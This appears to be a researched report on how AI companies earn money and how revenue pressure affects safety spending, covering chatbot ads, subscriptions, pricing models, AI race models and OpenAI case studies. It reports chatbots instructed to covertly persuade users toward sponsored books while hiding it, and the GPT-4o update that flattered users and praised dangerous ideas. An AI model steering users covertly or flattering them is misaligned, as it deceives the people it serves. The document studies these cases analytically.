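A randomized trial that hid ads from some free users for a year could distinguish these explanations by showing whether those users were more likely to stay and less likely to subscribe. OpenAI has more than a billion free users, so hiding ads from 1% of them would cover over 10 million people, enough to detect very small effects. OpenAI may already run such trials, but the results it has announced have no comparison group.

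### Experiments on ads inside the answer

Researchers have run randomized experiments on a different kind of advertising, in which the chatbot itself promotes a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a real catalog of Kindle titles. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

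| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

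Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. The detection score is the average over all participants, including the majority who noticed no bias and scored zero.

Position alone made little difference, and the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could have been due to chance. Persuasion had a large effect, and all five models were about equally persuasive. Labels and a warning lowered the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The chatbot that hid its intentions was less persuasive, presumably because it could not push as hard.

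Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the neutral chatbot produced about 7 extra choices of sponsored books per 100 shoppers, and the persuasive one about 41. If sellers paid $1 for each extra choice, the persuasive chatbot would earn its owner about six times as much as the neutral one. This difference roughly indicates how much revenue a company gives up by keeping ads out of its chatbot's answers, and how tempted it might become to include them.

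The experiment may overstate the effect on real shopping. Participants got the book free, so they lost little by choosing badly. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The persuasive chatbot therefore changed which book people picked without making them value it more. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether people would go back to a chatbot that had steered them.

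An earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one that worked personalized product mentions into its answers, or one that did the same but disclosed the ads. About half of the participants missed the ads even when they were disclosed. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. Adding the ads also lowered the model's scores on some standard tests by about 2%.

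Together, the two experiments suggest that a company would earn most in the short run from persuasive ads that users don't notice, but it might lose users when they found out. Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's current format, a labeled ad outside the answer, so the results don't show how much ChatGPT's ads will earn or how users will react.

### Commissions on sales

Shopping commissions failed for voice assistants because few people bought anything by voice. Chatbots have a better chance, since they can show several products side by side and answer questions about them. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. Digiday's *How Black Friday and Cyber Monday could ‘fast track’ OpenAI’s ad plan* describes it as the company's first step into shopping by AI agent. Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart before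 joining OpenAI, said the shopping experience had to be "fantastic" before OpenAI would consider ads.

OpenAI began showing ads about five months later. In August 2026, it described its business model as advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and usage-based access for developers. It did not list commissions, so they seem not to have become an important source of revenue in Instant Checkout's first year. Few people may have used it, few sellers may have joined, or OpenAI may have cared more about ads.

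People seem to buy things after consulting a chatbot. Nudge's marketing newsletter *Edition #515* reports, citing the web analytics company Similarweb, that 7% of desktop visits from ChatGPT to shopping sites ended in a purchase, compared with 5% from Google. Visitors from ChatGPT stayed for 15 minutes, and those from Google for 8. On the site of Ridge, which sells wallets, 12% of visits from ChatGPT led to a purchase, and sales came to more than $5 per visit.

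These figures don't show that ChatGPT is better than Google at persuading people to buy, because people who have consulted a chatbot may already be closer to a decision, as with Amazon's Rufus. A high purchase rate can also yield few sales if there are few visits. If ChatGPT sends a shop 1,000 visitors and Google sends 100,000, ChatGPT accounts for 70 sales and Google for 5,000.

Selling the click may earn OpenAI more than taking a share of the sale. Suppose a visitor brings a shop $5 in sales on average, and the shop keeps 30% of that, or $1.50, after paying for the goods. A 3% commission would earn OpenAI 15 cents per visitor, while the shop could bid up to $1.50 for the click and still break even. (Both percentages are invented.) The commission would have to be 30% to match the highest possible bid, and few shops would accept that on every order, including orders from existing customers.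 In an ad auction, shops push up the price themselves by bidding against each other.

Salvi and colleagues cite projections that AI shopping agents could generate up to $1 trillion in American retail revenue by 2030. A 3% commission on all of it would be $30 billion, shared among every company with a shopping agent, whereas OpenAI alone hopes to earn $100 billion from ads that year. They also cite an estimate that roughly 23% of Americans made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Like the high survey figures for voice shopping, this probably covers many kinds of behavior. A person who asks a chatbot about running shoes and then buys a pair in a store has made an AI-assisted purchase, but the chatbot's owner earns nothing from it.

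Amazon has an advantage here because it owns the shop. If Alexa for Shopping causes a sale, Amazon earns its usual profit on the goods and doesn't need a commission.

### Subscriptions

Chatbots can earn money directly from their users, which the older voice assistants could not. Few people would pay every month for timers and music controls, especially when their phones did the same things for free. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT. According to Contrary Research, its consumer plans cost $8, $20 or $200 a month. One $20 subscriber brings in as much as ads do from 96 users at the Cyber Monday pace.

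Advertising could therefore reduce OpenAI's total revenue if it draws enough people away from subscriptions. If 12.5 million subscribers, about one in eight, switched from a $20-a-month plan to a free one with ads, OpenAI would lose $3 billion a year in fees, as much as its ads would earn in a year at their highest rate so far.

*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) tested this risk in four experiments with 1,063 people. The experiments started with a choice between a limited free plan and a full paid one, then added a plan with ads and all the features. Free users moved up to the new plan, but some paying users moved down to it. People often prefer a middle option to two extremes, which marketing researchers call the compromise effect.

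When there were two middle options, one free with ads and one with fewer ads and a low fee, free users still moved up but subscribers mostly did not switch. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla suggest that subscribers kept their plans because the extra choice made comparison harder. The study measured intentions, and people may act differently when spending their own money. The middle plan also included every feature, which makes it more tempting to subscribers than a free plan with limits on use.

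Small changes to a chatbot might also affect how many people pay. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 282 real users of a travel-planning chatbot. The company told the chatbot to be enthusiastic with one group and neutral with another, and gave it no instruction about tone for the third. The first two groups bought more subscriptions than the third. It is odd that opposite instructions had similar effects, and with fewer than 100 people per group, a handful of purchases could explain the difference. Still, this is one of the few trials in which people spent their own money.

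### Why a flat fee loses money on heavy users

A flat fee works as long as light users pay for more than they use. The invented example below has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Eighty light users cost the provider $2 each, 15 moderate users cost $15 each, and 5 heavy users, who run coding agents, cost $200 each.

| Situation | Monthly revenue | Computing cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
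| Flat fee of $20 | $2,000 | $1,385 | $615 |
| Five light users become heavy users | $2,000 | $2,375 | −$375 |
| A limit holds each heavy user to $60 of computing | $2,000 | $685 | $1,315 |
| Heavy users move to a $200 plan | $2,900 | $1,385 | $1,515 |
| Heavy users pay $1.50 for each $1 of computing | $3,400 | $1,385 | $2,015 |
| All the heavy users leave | $1,900 | $385 | $1,515 |

Heavy users are 5% of subscribers but account for 72% of the cost. If five more people start running agents, the plan loses money. Raising everyone's price might not help, because light users get the least from the plan and would be the first to cancel, leaving the provider with customers who cost more on average to serve.

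Real use is even more uneven. Contrary Research reports that some users of coding tools on a $200 plan consumed more than $35,000 worth of use in a month. If the provider's own cost was 30% of that, in line with OpenAI's reported compute margin, such a customer cost it about $10,500. Covering the loss would take the fees of more than 50 other subscribers who used nothing.

### Limits, higher tiers and metered prices

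AI companies have tried all three remedies in the table. OpenAI's $200 plan was an early attempt at a higher tier. Its early losses showed that a higher price alone doesn't solve the problem, because it attracts the people who expect to use the product most.

Usage limits cap the cost of serving each subscriber. In the profit formula, a limit of Q requests a year guarantees a contribution of at least r − Q × c from each subscriber. For the imaginary chatbot in the first section, which broke even at 8,000 questions, a limit of 6,000 would guarantee at least $60 per user. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions in August 2025, after some customers had run its coding agent almost continuously.

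Limits also let a company change the real price without changing the fee. Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, a billing mistake undercounted subscribers' use of two versions of the model, Astra and Sol. After correcting it, the company told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. If this means 1.4 times the old rate of use for Astra, an allowance that used to last seven days now lasts five. Subscribers who want more can buy credits or move to a more expensive plan, so a subscription with limits works much like a metered price with a prepaid allowance.

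GitHub went furthest when it switched Copilot to billing by use in 2026. Metering removes the loss on heavy users, but it may discourage customers from experimenting. A programmer who would often let an agent try again at no extra charge may hesitate when each 50-step task costs $2.49, as in the earlier example. Businesses can weigh that price against the cost of an employee's time, which makes metering easier to accept at work than at home.

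Little public evidence shows whether customers stayed after these changes. ChatGPT still has more than 100 million subscribers, so limits have not driven them away in large numbers. OpenAI's revenue run rate barely changed in the two months to the end of November, but the company corrected its billing mistake only on November 25, too late to have much effect on that figure. A company could measure a limit's effect on cancellations by first introducing it for a random group of customers.

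Even a rise in cancellations would not prove that a limit had failed. In the example, the provider's contribution more than doubles if all the heavy users leave, because each cost $180 more than they paid. Losing them could still hurt the provider in the longer term, because heavy users of coding agents are often professional programmers, who may take their employers' much larger contracts with them if they move to a rival.

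## Economic models of pricing, competition and safety spending

Usage limits and higher-priced tiers can stop an AI company from losing money on its heaviest users, but a rival can still take its customers by charging less. Economic models help explain what happens then and what a company needs to earn back its costs, but only data can show whether a particular company meets those conditions.

### Selling a device cheaply to profit later

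Amazon's plan for the Echo followed the old razors-and-blades model of selling a device cheaply and making money on later purchases. The company had already tried this with its Kindle Fire tablet. Mitchell (2011), in *Amazon may cut itself on razors and blades theory*, relayed a report that the tablet cost a few dollars more to make than its $199 price.

Picker (2011), in *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)*, explains why this strategy should often fail. If one company loses money on razors, a rival can sell only the profitable blades. The first company recovers its loss only if its customers are loyal or it can keep other firms out of the blade market. A free razor doesn't make customers loyal, because they can take a free razor from another company. An expensive device, such as a games console, ties customers more closely to its maker if rival devices are expensive too.

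Suppose a company loses $20 on each speaker, and each owner spends $200 a year on household goods that earn the seller a 7% margin. The company would recover its loss in about 17 months if the speaker led owners to buy all of those goods from it, but would need about 14 years if they bought only a tenth of them there. The Echo tied its owners to Amazon only for what they bought by voice, which was little.

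Picker notes that Kindle owners could lose their library of ebooks if they switched to another e-reader, whereas people who switch razors have no such collection to lose, because blades are used up. A chatbot's memory of its user could discourage switching as the ebook library does, if the user can't take it to a rival.

Gillette's history doesn't fit the theory well. Its patents kept other firms out of the blade market from 1904 to 1921, yet it charged $5 for a razor, about a third of an average industrial worker's weekly wage. It started selling cheap razors only when the patents were running out. Rivals then began selling blades that fit its razors, but Gillette's profits rose. Picker finds this hard to explain. A company can evidently succeed without a legal tie, although Gillette's customers at least had to keep buying blades from someone.

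### Two companies selling the same chatbot

Suppose two companies sell chatbots that customers can't tell apart. Ten million people would each pay up to $20 a month for one. It costs $5 a month to serve a customer, and each company has fixed costs of $40 million a month, mostly for research and training.

If both companies charge $20 and split the market, each makes 5 million × $15 − $40 million = $35 million a month. If one cuts its price to $19, it wins every customer and makes $100 million, while the other loses $40 million. Each therefore has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches $5. At that price, customers pay only the cost of serving them, and each company loses its fixed costs of $40 million a month.

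Three things can stop the fall:

| What changes | Price per month | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 | Each company loses $40 million |
| Switching costs a customer the equivalent of $6 a month | $11 | Each loses $10 million |
| One chatbot is worth $8 a month more to every customer | $13 | The better one makes $40 million, the other loses $40 million |
| Each company can serve only 6 million people | $15 to $20 | Each makes about $20 million |

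With switching costs, a rival that offers newcomers a price of $5 can't attract anyone who pays $11 or less. The companies would need a switching cost of $8 to break even. Even then, they may give up the profit in advance to win customers. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on switching costs by the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes how firms use introductory offers and price wars to compete for customers who will later find it hard to leave. A customer who will pay $6 a month above cost for a year is worth $72, so a company could offer 14 months of free service to win that customer and still make a small profit.

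If each company can serve only 6 million customers, one that cuts its price leaves 4 million for its rival. The rival can charge them $20 and make $60 million before fixed costs. It would make the same by serving 6 million customers at $15, so neither company gains by going below $15.

*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) adds that AI companies sell speed as well as tokens, so a provider with limited capacity can charge more to customers who are in a hurry. The chip shortage helps keep prices up, but the long computing contracts that AI companies have signed could end it and leave the companies with high fixed costs just as prices start to fall.

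### Open-weight models and the price cuts of 2026

Companies that host open-weight models come closest to selling identical products. They didn't pay to train the models, so they can profit at prices only a little above the cost of running the chips. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 20 companies offered some of these models on OpenRouter.

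An open-weight model also limits what a company can charge for a closed one. In the example, if hosts sell an open model for $5, a closed model worth $8 more can sell for $13. If the open model improves until the difference is $3, the closed model can sell for only $8. Even with all 10 million customers, its owner would earn $30 million a month before fixed costs of $40 million.

Closed models have kept most of the market so far. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue (2025), who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models handled an average of 80% of tokens at six times the price of open ones. Customers must value something that benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability. Switching costs are a less likely explanation on OpenRouter, where changing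 models is easy.

No company keeps that advantage for long. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Du found that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so this drop is like going from about two equal-sized companies to about five.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in 2026, but that doesn't prove that prices are approaching cost. Serving a model may have become cheaper, or the companies may want to win customers early. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, favors the second explanation. It argues that charging developers a simple price per token, with no subscription or volume discount, suggests that the labs put growth ahead of short-term profit. However, large customers do negotiate discounts, so some pay less than the list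 price.

Profit margins are a better test. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue, and its adjusted margin stayed positive. These results are far from the outcome in which two identical companies recover none of their fixed costs. They fit a market in which the best model still earns a premium, as in the third row of the table.

### When cheaper AI raises total spending

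Lower prices may bring in more revenue if customers use much more AI as a result. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then

**new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)**

Spending rises after a price cut only if ε is greater than 1. The table shows what happens when the price of a task falls by 90%.

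| Elasticity (ε) | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2-fold | Falls 68% |
| 1 | Rises 10-fold | Stays the same |
| 1.1 | Rises 12.6-fold | Rises 26% |
| 1.5 | Rises 31.6-fold | Rises 3.2-fold |

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand just above 1 by comparing daily price changes among companies that host the same model. Part of that response comes from customers switching hosts, which doesn't add to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market could be below 1 in the short run. It may be higher over several years, because cheaper AI lets companies build products they couldn't afford to run before. The estimate is also preliminary, since hosts may change their prices in response to demand.

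The growth in token use doesn't by itself show how strongly demand responds to price. Use on OpenRouter rose almost 14,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, while the average price paid fell by about 39%. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 19, which is implausible. Better models and new customers must explain most of the growth.

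Raising profit is harder than raising revenue. If the cost of serving customers stays the same, a small price cut increases a company's contribution only if

**ε > price / (price − cost)**

At a gross margin of 43%, like OpenAI's in 2025, a price cut would raise contribution only if the elasticity of demand exceeded 2.3. At 70%, the elasticity would have to exceed 1.4. A company facing an elasticity of 1.1 would lose contribution by cutting prices at either margin, so it should cut them only if its costs have fallen, rivals force it to, or it expects customers to respond more strongly later.

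### Rewards for work that is easy to measure

A company that can't recover its fixed costs has to cut something, and safety research is one of those costs. But a company with plenty of money may still neglect safety if it rewards its staff for other things.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect measure x of the work and pays a wage of αx + β, where β is fixed pay and α is the reward per unit of measured output. In the paper's main case, the employee cares about total effort but not how it is divided among tasks. A reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach what the tests cover and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

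Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week on a fixed salary and follows instructions to spend 30 on product features and 10 on safety testing. An hour on features is worth $100 to the company and an hour on testing $150, so the week is worth $4,500. The company then introduces a bonus for features. The engineer responds by working 44 hours, all on features, and the value of the week falls to $4,400.

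Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure some of the work well. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. For an AI lab, this suggests a separate safety team whose pay and computing budget don't depend on sales, because the lab can easily count sales but can't observe the accidents that testing prevented.

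The original model is about individual workers, but the same reasoning may apply to a whole company if its investors reward revenue growth and can't judge its safety work.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

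A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of slightly reducing its safety:

- Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is se/μ.
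- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is now more likely to fail. The loss is 1/n.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Rival's success is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 0% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 60% |

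More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about capabilities all make the race more dangerous. If both teams in a two-team race with enmity e = 1 learn both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader has a reason to cut safety when the race is close.

The model has no customers, revenue or budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds limited resources, which each firm divides between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When there are more firms, a larger share again goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increases it when there are many.

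In a crowded race, firms continue even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. In the model, a firm also has a reason to credibly promise to slow down, because its rivals should then slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares putting more computing into safety with slowing development. In its model, three labs each put half their computing into making models more capable and 5% into safety. They get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing into safety lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, chosen to serve the labs' joint interest, lengthens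 the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. A single lab slowing down alone achieves much less. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, since none could get ahead. Such openness would make the race safer, although open-weight models make it harder for labs to recover their costs. But actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

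### When two rivals might slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle.

In the simplest version, both firms do better by keeping pace than by racing if

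**yearly disaster risk while racing ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits while racing**

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half and racing would raise profits by 20% a year, firms do better by keeping pace with safety research when racing carries a risk of at least 10% a year. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to.

Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier. Hidden progress makes it harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about hidden progress because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress lets them punish cheating. Labs watch and respond to each other, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

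### When customers or courts reward safety

Racing models mostly treat safety as a cost that brings in no revenue. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, instead considers a lab that sells its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model or spend money on making it safer themselves. When they do the work themselves, each reaches a safety investment of

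**k = (βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))**

where b is the cost of accidents, A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of safety data and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, making accidents four times as costly doubles the investment.

The lab may still invest too little because it has to share the benefit with its customers. Suppose a $6 million improvement would save them $10 million. If the lab can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it loses $1 million by making the improvement. Fines for accidents raise investment in this model but lower profits, and very strict rules could drive the lab out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the racing models.

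Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a model that may be unsafe. An early release wins market share, but a firm has to pay for part of any harm. A single firm chooses the right time for society if

**harm it doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = benefit to consumers / its own profit**

If a safe product would earn the firm $1 billion and give consumers another $3 billion of benefit, the firm should pay for a quarter of any harm. Making it pay for all the harm would delay useful products, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. With two firms, setting the right liability isn't enough, since each may release early to get ahead of the other. Alternatively, each may wait for the other to discover whether the technology is safe.

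Liability also fails when a company can't pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a company whose assets are too small to compensate its victims. Suppose a $50 million test would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. A company that could pay the full damages would run the test because it saves $100 million on average, but a company with only $1 billion would skip it because it saves at most $10 million. Large companies face this problem only with very large catastrophes. Compulsory insurance can help, because the insurer has a reason to care about the risk.

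### Thin margins and high profits

The models differ on whether richer labs are safer. Most of them don't include profit margins, so several entries in this table are extrapolations from the models.

| Model | Lab with thin margins | Lab with high profits |
|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Neglects safety if its funding depends on sales targets | Can afford fixed pay for safety staff, but neglects safety if it ties pay to sales |
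| Armstrong and colleagues | Cuts safety more if losing the race would ruin it | Cuts safety less if it could survive in second place |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Moves more slowly; more dangerous with few rivals, less with many | Moves faster; less dangerous with few rivals, more with many |
| Gan | No prediction, because customer revenue is not in the model | No prediction |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Races if a need for cash makes it impatient | Slows more readily if it can afford to be patient |
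| Tsoy | Invests less if customers can bargain its fees down | Invests more if it keeps more of the benefit |
| Choi and colleagues | Gains less from an early release, so waits longer | Gains more from an early release, so waits less |
| *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* | Ignores damages it could never pay | Takes most damages into account |

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "high profits." A lab with money in the bank is more patient and has more to lose in court, while a lab that expects large profits from its next model has a reason to hurry. Both can be true of the same lab, as they are of Anthropic after its share sale, so a lab's current margin alone is a poor predictor of its safety spending.

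### Which assumptions have data behind them

The pricing models have the best evidence, but it comes mostly from developers. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue. Their data and those of Demirer and colleagues end in 2025, and neither study measures how hard it is for ChatGPT subscribers to leave.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some support for their theory from research on electronics companies. These companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when some of the work was hard to measure, which fits the theory's prediction that companies avoid strong sales incentives in such cases. This evidence doesn't show how AI researchers divide their time.

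In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested racing behavior directly, though not at AI companies. Participants played in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

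Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 80% to 90% higher after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experiment is some evidence that rivals copy each other's risk-taking. It is less informative about disasters that harm everyone, because each player's unsafe moves endangered only that player.

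The evidence on liability comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental cases that companies take less care when they would be unable to pay for any damage they cause. Tsoy assumes, rather than shows, that businesses pay more for a safer AI model.

The chance of catastrophe has the weakest basis. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the inputs illustrative. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose the assumed speed. The results therefore assume, rather than show, that labs race that fast. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. None of these studies measured how an AI company's safety spending changes with its profits.

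## Case evidence on how revenue affects compute and safety decisions

The economic models can't settle whether richer labs are safer, so the remaining evidence comes from individual decisions in which revenue and caution seemed to conflict. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic and comes from company announcements, leaks and former employees.

### How labs divide their computing and staff

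No leading AI lab appears to publish its safety spending as a separate figure. OpenAI's audited accounts presumably include safety spending in research and development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, which helps explain why so little is public.

Outsiders can at least estimate how much computing goes to developing models and how much to serving customers:

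| Computing costs in 2025 | Developing models | Serving customers | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.6 billion | $8.4 billion | 56% |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The OpenAI row combines Microsoft's research and development charges in the audited accounts with Sacra's estimate of inference spending. It leaves out research computing from other suppliers, so the true share spent on development was probably higher. The Anthropic row is Epoch AI's estimate from press reports.

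Both columns include safety work, and the amount depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on computing. It uses $100 million for research on controlling future models, $300 million for training current models to refuse dangerous requests, and $400 million for running filters that screen customers' requests. The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 1%, 4% or 8%, depending on which of these it includes. The refusal training also makes the product easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably exclude it from safety spending.

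Staff counts give another rough estimate of safety spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures had left about 16. This count excludes people who work on misuse or product safety. Even at $5 million each for pay and computing, 30 researchers would have cost $150 million, or 2% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that companies should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. For OpenAI in 2025, a third would have been $6.4 billion.

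### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team that month and moved its work into other groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

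OpenAI says it never meant the promise for one team. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing to safety efforts "across the entire company". This purpose is broader than the original, because it could include filters and refusal training for current products.

The original wording was also much weaker than it sounded. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If "secured to date" meant the capacity OpenAI had in 2023, the promise came to the following:

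| Reading of the promise | Share of computing in 2024 | Share of computing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of 2023 capacity, in every year | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of all computing | 20% | 20% |

The shares in the first two rows would be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Either way, a team could get far less than 20% of the company's chips without OpenAI breaking its promise as worded. OpenAI has not published figures that would show which reading it used or whether it kept the promise.

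Revenue is a plausible cause of the shortage. OpenAI earned money from chips that served ChatGPT subscribers but not from chips that ran alignment experiments. But the team also competed for chips with researchers training the next model, and its most senior advocate, Sutskever, lost influence after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Leike's remark supports the commercial explanation. He had seen the decisions from inside, though he had also just lost the argument.

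### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad or dangerous ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the cause in two posts. During training, a model learns to produce answers that receive high scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new score rewarded flattery and weakened the effect of other scores that had limited it. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call", because its automatic tests looked good and a trial group of users liked the model. It had no test for flattery.

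By this account, OpenAI made a measurement error. In November 2025, The New York Times reported, based on interviews with employees, that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Return visits don't bring in money directly, but they help the company grow and give it more people to convert into subscribers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits this case well because OpenAI could measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and daily visits, but not yet the harm done by flattery.

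The quick withdrawal shows that OpenAI was willing to give up some popularity once the problem became public. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days.

### From "last resort" to advertising

Altman said in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and called ads a last resort. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, calls this the betrayal of a core promise and mentions it alongside the company's $10.9 billion third-quarter loss.

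Of the three OpenAI cases, the decision to run ads has the clearest link to revenue, because ads have hardly any other purpose. A company expects to use a last resort if it has to, and OpenAI's losses made that more likely, so "betrayal" is too strong a word for the decision. OpenAI says the ads pay for free access, which also benefits users who can't afford $20 a month.

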